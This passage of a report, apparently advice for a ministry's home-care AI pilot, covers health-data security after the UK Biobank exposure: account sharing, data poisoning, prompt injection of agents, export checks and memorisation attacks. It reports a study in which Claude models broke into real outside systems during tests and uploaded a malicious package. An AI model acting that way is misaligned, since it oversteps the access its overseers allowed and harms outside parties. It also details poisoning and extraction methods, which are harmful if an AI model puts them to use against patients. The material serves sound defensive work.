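The committee's account of the incident relies heavily on what the hospitals told it. The committee does not know who the sellers were or who stood to gain, but it believes that nobody bought the data. Its independent risk expert noted that without the tip-off, the charity might never have found out. The platform company checked for unusual downloads only after they had happened. medConfidential's *Biobank’s assurances get broken yet again* objects that the report does not say how many people had used the download function, or for what data. This is a fair objection because the three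 listings show only the exports that somebody advertised. The charity has since begun to review logs going back to mid-2024, but the logs may be incomplete.

UK Biobank followed the Five Safes, a British framework for judging whether data, projects, people, settings and outputs are safe. Under "outputs" it listed its review of researchers' publications, and under "settings" a contract with strict security terms. An organisation can claim to meet all five without anyone opening an exported file, so a ministry whose supplier cites the framework should ask who opens exported files.

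The charity, NHS England and the government knew about the gap in 2025, when they agreed to keep family doctors' (GP) records off the platform until it had output checks. The government approved researchers' use of the coded GP records in February 2026, with NHS England legally responsible for them, according to Digital Health's *UK Biobank to get access to GP patient data for research* (2026). The agreement presumably kept those records out of the tables that leaked two months later, but it did not protect the hospital diagnoses already on the platform.

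### Signing in with a borrowed account

At least two of the three exports began with a borrowed account. UK Biobank's platform has multi-factor authentication, though the report does not say when it was added. This does little to stop deliberate account sharing, because a researcher can also hand a colleague their security key.

People usually share accounts to save time. If it takes four weeks to approve a new user and a temporary worker stays for six, lending them an account will seem harmless to a busy supervisor. The ministry can make sharing less tempting by approving people faster, or by letting each developer get two or three reserve staff vetted before the pilot starts.

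The platform can also make it harder for developers to lend their accounts. Some security keys work only with their owner's fingerprint. The platform can accept only laptops that the ministry issued, allow one session per account, and raise an alarm when an account is active for twenty hours a day or in two cities at once. None of these measures stops a colleague from using an unlocked screen, so sessions should lock after a few idle minutes.

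UK Biobank required institutions to confirm once a year that everyone with access was correctly registered, so a temporary worker could arrive and leave between confirmations. A pilot with three developers can ask each for this confirmation monthly and compare the answers with the logs. UK Biobank banned the hospitals in the three cases, which gives institutions a reason to supervise their staff but also punishes researchers who did nothing wrong.

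### Bringing data and software in

Before starting work, the developer will want to bring material into the workspace, such as a public list of care homes, software packages or a pre-trained model. Outside data can help someone re-identify people, and it can corrupt the work of everybody who uses it.

Data poisoning means adding or changing training examples so that a model learns something false. A few rows are enough if they concern a small group. Suppose the pool covers 700,000 pensioners, of whom 200 have a rare illness, and 120 of those 200 needed home care within a year. A model should learn that the risk is 60%. If somebody uploads a supplementary file with 400 invented patients who have the illness and never needed care, the share falls to 120 out of 600, or 20%. Municipalities using the model will then get predictions that most of these patients can manage alone. The invented rows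 make up less than 0.06% of the table, so the model's overall accuracy will barely change.

If the spin-off puts this file in a shared folder and the other two developers train on it, all three models will be wrong in the same way, and the ministry may take their agreement as a sign that they are right. The spin-off may have got the file from somewhere else and shared it in good faith. The ministry should keep a set of test records that no participant can add to or change, and check results for small groups as well as the average. It should also record where each shared file came from and which models used it, so that it can withdraw a bad file and retrain only those models.

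Poisoned software is more dangerous because it acts as soon as a developer loads it. It runs with that developer's permissions, so a malicious package that one participant adds to a shared library can read the code and data of every other developer who loads it. Most packages also depend on others, so a developer who installs one may unknowingly install dozens.

The usual defence is to give the workspace no direct connection to public software repositories. Staff copy approved packages to an internal library, record a fingerprint of each version, and let developers install only from there. Waiting two weeks before accepting a new version gives others time to discover whether it is malicious, though an urgent security fix may be needed sooner. Each developer should have a separate copy, and nobody should be able to approve a package they submitted.

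UK Biobank was late to control uploads. Its committee asked for controls on incoming data "as soon as available", and UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* now lists a block on uploads from untrusted sources among the new controls.

### Asking a chatbot for help

A developer who gets stuck during the analysis may paste an error message into a public AI chatbot, and that message can include the row of data that caused the error. The chatbot's provider then holds the record under its own terms, and the ministry has no contract that requires the provider to delete it.

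In March 2025 a contractor for the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority in Australia uploaded a spreadsheet to ChatGPT. The spreadsheet had more than 12,000 rows about people in a programme for flood-hit homeowners, including names, addresses and some health information. When the authority disclosed the breach that October, it estimated that up to 3,000 people might be affected and said it had no evidence that anybody had made the data public.

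Senior officials can also put sensitive data at risk. Politico reported in January 2026 that Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, had uploaded contracting documents marked "for official use only" to the public version of ChatGPT in the summer of 2025. The documents were not classified, but the uploads triggered automated alerts. His department blocked the tool for most staff, but he had obtained special permission to use it. The agency said his use had been short and limited, with controls in place.

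Neither case involved an AI pilot or a secure workspace. In New South Wales, the contractor had the spreadsheet on a computer with internet access, and a workspace that blocks outgoing connections would have stopped the upload. CISA had a block in place but made an exception for one senior person. A ministry should therefore allow no exceptions for computers that can read the pool.

A ban on outside chatbots works better if developers have an alternative. The ministry can install a model with downloadable weights on the workspace's own computers, so that questions and any records in them stay inside. This model may be weaker than the best commercial chatbots, but developers will have less reason to retype a problem into one on their phones.

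### Giving AI agents an account

Developers increasingly hand work to AI agents, systems that plan a task and run commands to carry it out. An agent that uses a developer's account has all the developer's rights, works through the night, and can read an entire table in the time a person takes to read one page. It can also mistake data for instructions. If a nurse's note contains a sentence telling the reader to copy the file elsewhere, an agent may copy it, where a person would find the sentence odd and ignore it.

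*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

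Those tests asked models to attack computers, which nobody would ask of an agent that predicts home care, so they do not show how often an agent in a pilot would misbehave. They do show that an agent told it is in a closed environment may still be able to reach the internet. Ministry staff should try to reach the internet from inside the workspace before any agent gets an account, and again whenever the network changes.

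In one of the cases, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. A workspace that installs directly from public repositories could receive such a package, which is another reason to keep an internal library.

An agent needs its own account, so that the logs distinguish its actions from the developer's. Its rights can be narrower than the developer's, allowing it to read the reduced table and write to one folder but not to install software or send anything to the airlock. A named person should submit its results and take responsibility for them. The model behind the agent must run inside the workspace, because otherwise every record the agent reads goes to an outside company.

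### Getting results past the airlock

By evening the developer has a result to take home. At a working airlock, the file goes through these steps:

1. The developer puts the file in an outgoing folder and states what it contains and why it has to leave.
2. The platform locks the file and records its fingerprint, so that nobody can swap it after the check.
3. A person or a program looks for anything that describes individuals.
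4. The platform releases the file, or returns it with a reason.
5. The ministry keeps a copy of every released file, so that it can compare later leaks with what it let out.

UK Biobank's guidance on publishing results has rules a checker can use. Researchers should round counts to a multiple of at least five, hide very small ones, and calculate totals from the published figures. The last rule matters because if a table gives a total of 40 patients, shows 38 in one district and hides the count for the other, readers can work out that the hidden number is 2.

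Many leaks will be accidental. A scatter plot may have one dot for each pensioner, a program's log may include the rows it failed to read, and a spreadsheet may contain the source data in a hidden sheet. Opening a file in its usual program will not always reveal such data, so checkers need tools that list everything in the file. A trained model needs separate tests, since nobody can find a memorised record by looking through the weights.

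#### Why a size limit is not enough

After the incident, UK Biobank began to limit the size of files that researchers can export, according to PHG Foundation's *What the UK Biobank data exposure should mean for the Health Data*. Xtalks' *500000 UK Biobank records leaked and listed for sale on Alibaba* adds that the charity planned to monitor exports daily for unusual activity.

A size limit on exports has the same weakness as a limit on administrators' copies, since a patient user can remove the data in pieces. A table of 500,000 people with 50 fields of four characters each holds 100 million characters, or 100 MB. With a limit of 10 MB a day, an ordinary user can export the whole table in ten days if nobody reads the exports. Compressing the file first or borrowing a second account would shorten this.

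The export limit also stops harmless work. A study that tests 10 million genetic variants and writes 50 characters about each one produces 500 MB of results, five times the size of the stolen table, with no rows about individual people. A limit is still useful for slowing a thief down and for drawing attention to somebody who exports exactly 10 MB every day, but only if someone monitors the exports.

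#### Checking by hand or by program

If users export 1,000 files a day and each takes ten minutes to check, reading every file takes about 167 hours of work a day. That requires 21 checkers if each spends eight hours a day checking, or 28 at a more realistic six hours, before counting holidays and sickness.

UK Biobank estimated that a manual airlock would need more than 80 full-time staff, and gave this as a reason for building an automated one. The estimate is plausible for a resource of that size. At ten minutes a file, 80 people could check 3,840 files in an eight-hour day, which is about one file every seven or eight working days for each of the 28,582 researchers the charity emailed when it closed the platform.

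The home-care pilot is much smaller. If its three developers export 20 files a day between them, checking the files takes three hours and twenty minutes, less than half of one person's working day. UK Biobank's staffing problem therefore does not justify a ministry running a pilot like this without an airlock.

For larger pools, a program can sort the files first and send only the suspicious ones to a person. Suppose there are 1,000 files a day, one of them is harmful, and a person takes ten minutes to check each file. If the program flags 95% of harmful files and mistakenly flags 5% of harmless ones, the person receives about 51 files a day and needs eight and a half hours to check them, instead of 167 hours for all 1,000. The program will also miss a harmful file about once every twenty days. Whether that is acceptable depends on what is in the pool.

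Automatic checks are consistent, but a dishonest user who can submit unlimited files can keep changing the layout of a stolen table until one version passes. Rejections should therefore count against the account, and a few in one week should prompt a phone call. A person should also read a random sample of approved files, because otherwise the ministry won't know how much stolen data the checks miss.

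People also make mistakes when checking files, particularly when the files are dull and nearly all harmless, but they are better than programs at noticing that a result has nothing to do with the project. The best arrangement is probably for a program to block obvious tables of individual records and a person to decide the rest, with the program taking over more only after its error rate is known.

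UK Biobank plans a similar system. It split the purchase into a framework that receives the files and an AI "decision engine" that assesses them. Its report gives the date for the automated system as early 2027 in one place and the second quarter in another.

### Closing the platform and recalling old copies

On 23 April 2026, at the government's request, UK Biobank closed the platform to everybody and stopped all running analyses. On 1 June its board accepted the committee's nine recommendations:

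1. Report incidents to a standing committee of the board within 24 hours. In April, the full board heard about the listings after a week.
2. Hold contact details for every participant and be able to write to all of them on the same day. The emails and letters had taken from 28 April to 7 May, and many people heard the news from the media first.
3. Commission an outside review of the security of its systems.
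4. Review how researchers get access, including monitoring and sanctions.
5. Set up a security team that looks for misuse and for leaked data online.
6. Remove the copies that researchers had already downloaded, and audit the deletions.
7. Prevent downloads of individual records with an airlock, manual at first, and control what comes in.
8. Commission research with similar organisations on how easily people can be re-identified, including with new AI models.
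9. Have the board decide again how much risk of exposure it will accept.

The sixth may be the hardest to carry out. About 1,500 institutions were allowed to download data before August 2024, and about 700 of them have not confirmed that they deleted it. About 200 more have exemptions from the download ban, most of them until the end of 2026. In April 2026 about 1,200 projects were still legitimately working with downloaded records, and the last of these may continue until April 2027.

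These copies mostly leak through carelessness, when researchers publish their analysis code on sites such as GitHub, as journals often require, and include the data by mistake. Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security*, said that UK Biobank data had leaked publicly hundreds of times in the past year, and that two data points can be enough to identify a participant. UK Biobank says it knows of nobody who has been identified without their own cooperation. The Guardian's demonstration of the problem, which had a participant's cooperation, shows that someone who knows a little about a participant could find them in the data, but not that a hostile person has done so.

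The charity can best enforce its rules by controlling access to the platform. Collins (2026) says in *UKB-RAP*, a message from the charity's chief executive to researchers, that only people and institutions that have completed their training, annual reports and data deletion may return. This gives institutions that still need the data a reason to comply, but it gives little reason to a group that finished its work years ago. Confirmation of deletion is also not proof, because an auditor can inspect the places where a copy should have been but not every laptop. A ministry that never sends out files will not have to get copies deleted or check that they were.

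The closure has lasted much longer than planned. UK Biobank first told researchers to expect the platform back in early May, and some researchers reported that they would miss thesis deadlines and funding milestones. It then planned a phased reopening from September, which would let people work on the platform but not download results until a manual airlock was ready. Researchers were still locked out in mid-September.

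On 22 October the chief executive wrote that an independent security firm had confirmed that the platform met requirements. The platform still needed approval from the government and the national bodies that supply health data, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). The latest evidence of reopening is an invitation dated 26 November to a users' meeting on 16 December. University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) mentions "the dataset reopening" in stages but not anybody having logged in again. UK Biobank is not yet accepting applications for new projects.

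Researchers might have lost far less time if the platform had been able to stop exports without shutting down the workspace. A ministry can build a single setting that does this before the pilot starts. Staff could then stop all exports within minutes of a suspected leak, and developers could continue their analysis while someone found out what data had left.

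## How a trained model stores and reveals personal records

Someone checking a model before it leaves a secure data environment cannot find a pensioner's diagnosis by reading the model's weights, but the right question can still make the model output it. How likely that is depends on the record, the kind of model and what the person asking already knows.

### How records get into the weights

Suppose the software company trains a model to predict each pensioner's chance of needing home care. Training works roughly like this:

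1. The model combines the details in one pensioner's row with its weights and produces a prediction, say a 30% chance.
2. The training program compares the prediction with what happened. If the woman did need care, 30% was too low.
3. The program changes every weight slightly, in whichever direction would have improved the prediction.
4. It does the same for the other rows, usually going through the whole table several times.

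Language models and models of patient histories learn in the same way, except that they predict the next item in a sequence, such as a word or a diagnosis. The usual penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true item. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 50% and 4.6 for a probability of 1%, so surprising items change the weights more. In theory, as Savine (2024) notes in *AI Safety*, a model could reach the lowest penalty by memorising what follows every partial sequence in its training data. Very large datasets mostly prevent this.

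*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) explains that a model's weights store statistical relationships instead of separate entries like those in a database. No single weight holds a person's record, and even the people who build a model usually cannot tell which information it has kept, or where.

Most people's records leave almost no trace in a trained model. If the pool has 5,000 women in their seventies with diabetes and one hospital stay, their rows all push the weights in much the same direction, and leaving one out changes very little. A man of 97 with a rare blood disease and a very high income is more exposed. No other row resembles his, so training can reduce the error on him only by fitting some of the weights to him. Repetition has a similar effect, because a row that appears sixteen times because of a faulty join pushes the weights sixteen times.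 Medical notes are especially repetitive, since doctors often copy text from one visit's note into the next.

Deleting the records of the most unusual people does not stop a trained model from revealing personal data. *SoK* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites research on a "privacy onion effect", in which removing the most exposed records leaves others exposed in their place.

### Measuring what a model has memorised

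Counterfactual memorisation measures how much better a model does on a record because that record was in its training data. Savine gives the formula, which in slightly simplified notation is:

mem(*x*) = E[*M*(*f*, *x*), trained with *x*] − E[*M*(*f*, *x*), trained without *x*]

Here *x* is the record, *f* is a trained model, and *M* measures how well the model performs on the record, for example by the probability it gives to the true outcome. E is the average over many models, each trained on a different random selection of the data.

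Suppose a developer trains twenty models, each on a random half of the pool, and the 97-year-old man, who did need home care, is in ten of the halves. The ten models trained with his row give that outcome an average probability of 0.90, and the ten trained without it give 0.15, so his memorisation score is the difference, 0.75. For a 74-year-old with diabetes, the averages might be 0.81 and 0.80, giving a score of 0.01.

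A model with a score near zero can still cause harm. If both averages for the man were 0.95, anyone who typed in his details would learn that he probably needs care. That prediction would come from other people's records, so leaving him out of the pool would not have protected him.

Training twenty copies of a large language model would cost too much for most pilots, so researchers often train one model and compare people in its training data with similar people outside it.

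### What an attacker has and what they gain

Attackers can use a model in different ways, depending on how much they know already:

| Attack | What the attacker has | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Access to the model, and often the beginning of a record or a few identifying details | Further details from the record |
| Membership inference | A person's record, or most of it | Whether that record was in the training data |
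| Attribute inference | Most of a person's record | The probable value of a missing field |

Membership inference tries to determine whether a record was used to train a model, relying on models usually being more confident about records they were trained on. Membership can itself be sensitive. KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Disclosure* that knowing someone's record was used to train a hospital's model reveals that the person was a patient there. Membership would reveal very little in the home-care programme, because the pool covers everyone over 70, but it would matter much more for a pilot whose model was trained only on the records of soldiers treated for trauma.

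Attribute inference is the hardest to judge, because a good medical model also fills in missing fields. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) uses tuberculosis as an example. A model should suggest it for a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough, but not for a 36-year-old with high blood pressure and knee pain merely because that person's tuberculosis was in the training data.

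### Asking the same question many times

Early attackers didn't need to know anything about the people in the data. In 2021 Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of word-for-word passages of training data, including names and contact details, from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. According to KC and colleagues, they generated text in bulk and picked out what the model had probably memorised. Researchers later did the same to commercial chatbots on a much larger scale.

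Later tests usually gave the model the beginning of a training passage and checked whether it continued with the rest. Most made only one attempt, with the model choosing the likeliest next token (a word or part of a word) at every step. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) showed in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* that such tests can miss memorised text. They gave Pythia, an open language model, the first 50 tokens of a passage and looked for the next 50. The model produced 36 correct tokens, but the true 37th was only its second choice, so the single test failed. When the model chose at random among likely tokens, as many chatbots do, it produced all 50 in 16.2% of attempts, so an attacker would need about six tries on average.

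If a record appears with probability *p* in each answer, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent answers is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For *p* = 0.001, one query has a 0.1% chance of revealing the record, 1,000 queries have a 63% chance, and about 3,000 have a 95% chance. Ten accounts that each ask 100 questions have the same combined chance as one account that asks 1,000.

The attacker still has to recognise the right answer. A true record with a probability of 0.1% would typically appear once among a thousand answers, and the other 999 may look equally plausible. Hayes and colleagues point out that attackers can check some secrets, such as card numbers, elsewhere. A diagnosis is harder to check. But an answer with a probability of 16.2% would appear about 160 times in a thousand and would stand out without checking.

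### Telling memorisation from chance and copying

A model can output a training record without having memorised it. In the simplest case, a user puts the record in the prompt and asks the model to repeat it. Less obviously, the model can match a record by chance. Many diabetics' records continue with the same drug and the same blood test, so a model will often correctly predict the next few entries for people who were never in its training data.

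Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, deal with both problems by running the same test on similar text from outside the training data. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages that an open model, OLMo 2, had trained on and 5,000 from entries dated after its training ended. They gave the model 50 tokens of each and let it continue:

| Length of continuation | Exact matches, training text | Exact matches, other text |
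|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

Chance prediction could therefore explain about a quarter of the apparent 10-token extractions, but almost none of the 50-token ones. When the researchers used a repeat-after-me prompt on 3,000 texts of each kind, the model reproduced both equally often, so the comparison correctly showed no sign of memorisation.

The comparison can also set a threshold. Suppose a developer has 999 comparison passages and accepts false alarms on 1% of text outside the training data. The threshold is then the tenth-highest score among the 999, and a training passage counts as memorised only if it scores higher. For a health model, the comparison group should be patients similar in age and medical history to those in the training data. The ministry has to set their records aside before training starts, because patients whose records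 were used in training can't serve as the comparison group.

A model can also memorise text that is practically impossible to extract by querying it. Cooper and colleagues found that 68.5% of the novel *The Da Vinci Code* lay in passages that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised by this standard. Only 12.3% would very probably come out word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. Some of the rest would take more queries than anyone could send.

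A model can still expose short records, because an attacker who has the weights and a list of candidates can calculate the probability of each one directly. If a pensioner's income band is the only missing field and there are ten bands, the attacker needs ten calculations.

How easily a model reveals records also matters legally. According to KC and colleagues, when the European Data Protection Board assesses whether a model is anonymous, it considers how likely someone is to be able to extract personal data from it or obtain the data through queries.

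### Language models trained on medical text

Developers often fine-tune an existing language model, meaning they train it further on their own material. Savine fine-tuned Llama 2, a model with about seven billion weights, on roughly 3,000 short descriptions of drug side effects from published case reports. A membership test, which is meant to distinguish training texts from others, then ranked a training text above one not used in training in 68% to 83% of pairs, depending on the version of the experiment. Guessing would give 50%. The test reached 80% even in a version where fine-tuning added only 262,144 adjustable numbers to the model.

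Savine also put one text into the training data sixteen times, then gave the fine-tuned model the first half of that text. With very little randomness in the choice of words, the model reproduced the whole second half. With more randomness, it reproduced about a fifth. Since the reports were public, some of them may already have been in Llama 2's original training data.

A fine-tuned model may store personal identifiers even when its task doesn't require them. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) examines this in tasks such as classifying notes or planning follow-up care, where identifiers appear in the model's input but never in the answers it should give. The tests only query the model, giving it the text that came just before the identifier.

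An attacker is unlikely to have half of somebody's medical note, so Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, varied how much the attacker knew. They further trained Qwen3.5-9B, a language model with downloadable weights, on 378,035 identifiable notes about 26,948 patients of small American family practices. Prompting the model with public facts such as age, occupation and number of children revealed very little training text and predicted sensitive diagnoses no better than guessing.

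Prompts containing appointment details revealed far more. The researchers entered a patient's name, date of birth, last visit date, doctor and practice, which a billing clerk or a relative might know. In 95.9% of attempts, the model's answer included text copied from that patient's notes, on average from 2.81 different notes. The answers also pointed to patients' diagnoses. Given one patient who had an abortion and one who had not, a ranking based on the answers would rate the first as more likely to have had one about 91% of the time. For HIV, the figure was 82%.

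Ronaghi and colleagues matched patients in the training data with similar patients outside it, to separate memorisation from guesses based on age and sex. They also found that 36% of the copied text was standard wording that reveals nothing, so the 95.9% figure overstates the harm. They included only patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis in the training data, to show something close to the worst case.

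A pilot would normally remove names and dates of birth, which the attack partly relied on. A visit date and a small practice might still single out a note, but the study did not test those two alone.

### Models trained on coded health records

Many health models are trained on sequences of codes for diagnoses, drugs and laboratory tests instead of text. Tonekaboni and colleagues tested one such model, EHRMamba2, which was trained on MIMIC-IV, a public set of de-identified hospital records. In their test, the attacker could only send prompts. The researchers entered a patient's age, or the first 10, 20 or 50 codes of the patient's record, after removing any code directly related to the condition they were looking for. They generated many continuations for each patient and flagged the patient if more than 30% contained a sensitive diagnosis.

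| What the attacker knew | Flagged for infectious disease | Flagged for substance abuse | Flagged for mental illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First 10 codes | 6 | 49 | 8 |
| First 20 codes | 8 | 41 | 11 |
| First 50 codes | 23 | 162 | 202 |

With 50 codes, the model was right about 41% of the patients it flagged for infectious disease, 58% of those it flagged for substance abuse and 72% of those it flagged for mental illness. It missed most patients with these conditions, including 89% of those with a mental illness.

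These counts do not prove memorisation, because the researchers did not compare them with the same counts for patients outside the training data. One patient flagged for HIV had very low levels of a type of immune cell, which would also make a doctor suspect HIV. Another flagged patient was a 48-year-old with a history of falls, and 31% of the continuations for that patient included alcohol abuse. Tonekaboni and colleagues treat that case as suspicious, but falls are a known consequence of drinking and 31% is barely over the threshold.

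The researchers then changed only the age in some prompts. If a small change in age makes the diagnosis disappear, the model may have tied it to one person. In the two cases they describe, one of hepatitis C and one of alcohol abuse, patients of similar ages got similar predictions, which suggests the model had learned a general pattern.

The remaining tests found little. A membership test on 10,000 samples showed no significant difference between patients in the training data and others. A test that looked for sensitive diagnoses in the model's numerical representations of patients did about as well as guessing. The model flagged nobody over 85, although this group makes up only about 5% of the data. Prompts with a diagnosis that occurs only once in the data raised two alarms, but the diagnoses, sedative dependence and a mild manic episode, were already sensitive.

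Some of the difference from Ronaghi's results probably comes from the data, because a sequence of common codes fits many people, whereas a name and an appointment date point to one patient's notes. EHRMamba2 also produced rare codes less often than they occur in its training data. But these tests covered only one model trained on one dataset, and a model trained for longer or on fewer people could behave differently.

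### People with very regular lives

People with ordinary records are also at risk. In *Secrets Everywhere*, Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck (2026) studied models that predict where a person will go next, using three public datasets of movements in Shanghai, Shenzhen and a Japanese urban area. They trained each model on 2,000 paths, each covering three days in half-hour steps, and compared every training path with at least 100 similar paths from outside the training data.

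If a model has memorised nothing, about 10% of its training paths should rank among the most likely tenth of their comparison group. For a simple neural network, the share was 22% in Shanghai, 67% in Shenzhen and 89% in Japan. The models learned from only 2,000 paths and would probably have memorised less with a larger training set.

In Shenzhen, the network memorised people who kept returning to a few places more strongly than people who moved around widely, probably because a person who stays at home all day adds the same location to the data dozens of times. In the Japanese data, movements varied so much that the network rarely predicted the next place correctly, and it memorised paths instead. Kouam and colleagues conclude that people with very regular movements and people with highly unusual ones are both exposed.

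The researchers also tried to recover three-day paths. They gave the program the first 6, 12 or 24 hours of each path and counted how many guesses it needed to find the rest. In the Shanghai data, the more strongly a model had memorised a path, the fewer guesses the program needed. This link was weaker in other data.

Choosing a small model does not prevent memorisation. One very small model predicted badly in Shenzhen and still memorised more than the larger ones. In a health pool, the equivalent of a regular traveller might be a dialysis patient, whose record can repeat the same treatment code about 150 times a year.

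### Comparing a classifier, a record model and a chatbot

A classifier, such as a model that scores pensioners for home care, returns only a number or a category, so an attacker cannot get a record just by querying it. An attacker with the weights can try to work back from its outputs to the training data, for example by changing a random image until the classifier assigns it to a certain class with high confidence. Wen and colleagues report the objection that this recovers only a typical member of the class.

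In a home care model, the typical member of a class would be an average pensioner, not a particular person. In a face recognition system, each class may be a single traveller, so the typical member could be a likeness of that person. Algorithms like those that South Korean companies trained on border photographs may therefore need as much protection as the photographs.

| Kind of model | What a query returns | What an attacker usually needs | What the attacker might get |
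|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | A score or category | Most of a person's record | A missing field, or confirmation that the person was in the data |
| Model of coded health records | A continued medical history | A long part of the person's earlier history | A sensitive diagnosis that may only be a good guess |
| Chatbot fine-tuned on notes | Free text | A name and appointment details | Passages from the notes |

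No study has tested all three on the same patients, so this order could change with the data. For example, a classifier trained on 500 people may well reveal more than a chatbot trained on millions of notes with duplicates and names removed.

Many chatbots also have a memory feature, which saves what users type and brings it into later conversations. KC and colleagues distinguish this from memorisation because the operator can find and delete a saved conversation but not a record in the model's weights. If municipal care coordinators used a chatbot in the home-care pilot, the ministry would have to control both saved conversations and memorised records. To plan staffing, the municipalities need only a score for each client, which a classifier can provide.

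## Training a model so that it reveals less

A model memorises some records only because developers didn't clean the data or stopped training too late. Cleaning the data and stopping earlier take little effort, but they don't show developers how much risk remains. Differential privacy lets developers quantify that risk, but it usually makes the model less accurate.

### Cleaning the table and stopping in time

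Models memorise repeated records more strongly, so developers should remove duplicates first. They can find exact copies by computing a fingerprint of each row. Notes that doctors paste from one visit to the next need a looser check, such as flagging any two notes that share a run of 50 words. Repeats within one patient's history also count, so developers can replace a dialysis patient's 150 identical codes with a single entry saying "dialysis, three times a week, all year", which keeps nearly all the useful information. Developers should do all of this before setting aside test records, because a test record with a copy in the training data makes the model look better than it is.

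Removing duplicates does not protect a 97-year-old man whose single row resembles no other. Developers can make him less conspicuous by merging categories. They might put every diagnosis code that fewer than 50 people have into a broader group, so that his rare blood disease becomes "anaemia", and record his age as "90 or over". His combination of broad categories may still be unique. Merging also makes the model less useful to patients with rare diseases, because it can then only give them the prediction for the broader group.

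The home-care score doesn't need the text of doctors' notes. If the notes contain something useful, such as whether a patient lives alone, staff can turn it into a yes-or-no column inside the workspace and leave the text out of the training data. They will make some mistakes, but the model can't repeat sentences from the notes if it wasn't trained on them.

A formula with 50 weights cannot store the details of 700,000 pensioners. Decision trees sort people by a series of yes-or-no questions, but if a branch ends in a single pensioner, its prediction is what happened to that person, so developers should require at least 100 people in every final group. Small size alone does not guarantee privacy, as Kouam and colleagues' test of a very small movement model showed.

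Developers can also stop training earlier. Each pass through the table adjusts the weights to fit the same rows again. Suppose that over ten more passes the average penalty falls from 0.30 to 0.22 on the training data but stays at 0.31 on pensioners held back from training. The model is then learning details of its training rows that don't improve its predictions for anyone else, so stopping before those ten passes would not reduce accuracy. However, the model can memorise a few unusual people even when the averages show no problem.

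### Keeping secrets in a database

Facts about individuals are safest outside the training data. If coordinators want a chatbot to answer questions about a client, developers can train it on general material and let it look up the client's file when somebody asks. The database checks whether the coordinator may see the file, records the request and returns only the information needed to answer the question. Staff can correct or delete the file the same day.

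The check has to run in the database, under the coordinator's account. If the chatbot can read every file and is only instructed to be discreet, a user may get it to ignore the instruction. Files it looks up also end up in the conversation logs, so the logs need the same protection as the database.

This works for facts about known clients, but it cannot replace training when the aim is to find patterns. The developers of the home-care score, for example, need to know what happened to hundreds of thousands of pensioners.

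### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change a result. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (Cyffers, 2025) illustrates it with a survey method from 1965. Suppose an interviewer asks pensioners whether they have fallen this year. Each pensioner secretly flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth is.

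People who have fallen say "yes" 75% of the time, and people who have not say "yes" 25% of the time. A "yes" is therefore three times as likely from a person who has fallen, which is some evidence but far from proof. The interviewer can still work out the overall share of people who have fallen. If that share is *p* and 40% of people say "yes", then 0.25 + 0.5*p* = 0.40, so *p* is 30%.

The general definition compares two datasets, *D* and *D′*, that are identical except for one person's data. A randomised procedure *M* is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results:

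P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × P[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits how far apart the two probabilities may be. In the survey their ratio is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for cases in which that limit fails. For a trained model, the result is the complete set of weights.

Ignoring δ, seeing the result can multiply an attacker's odds that a person is in the data by at most e^ε. An attacker who is 10% sure has odds of 1 to 9. With ε = 1, these become at most 2.7 to 9, or about 23%.

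| ε | Odds grow at most | Attacker 10% sure before | Attacker 0.01% sure before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 10.9% | 0.011% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 23% | 0.027% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 45% | 0.074% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.7% | 23% |

These figures are upper limits, and a real attacker may learn far less. They hold against any attacker, whatever that person knows and whatever methods are invented later. Brännvall and colleagues therefore think such a guarantee suits weights that the ministry cannot take back after release. The guarantee also holds however the model is used afterwards, so municipalities can send a privately trained model a million questions without weakening the protection of the people in its training data.

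The ministry should require a δ well below 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of people in the data. A procedure that picks one person at random and publishes their whole record satisfies the definition of differential privacy if δ is at least 1/*n*. For 700,000 pensioners, 1/*n* is about 0.0000014.

The guarantee also does not prevent good guesses based on other people's records, such as a guess that a neighbour who has fallen twice will need care.

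### How private training works

The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues (2025), in *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training*, give the standard form. Applied to the home-care table, which has one row per pensioner, it goes like this:

1. The program draws a random batch, giving every pensioner the same small chance of selection.
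2. For each pensioner in the batch, it computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how each weight should change to reduce the error on that person.
3. It clips every gradient that is too long. If the limit is 1, an ordinary pensioner's gradient of length 0.4 stays as it is, and the 97-year-old's gradient of length 8 shrinks to 1.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise to every number in the total, divides by the batch size and changes the weights.
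5. It enters the privacy cost of the step in a running account, and stops when the account reaches the agreed ε.

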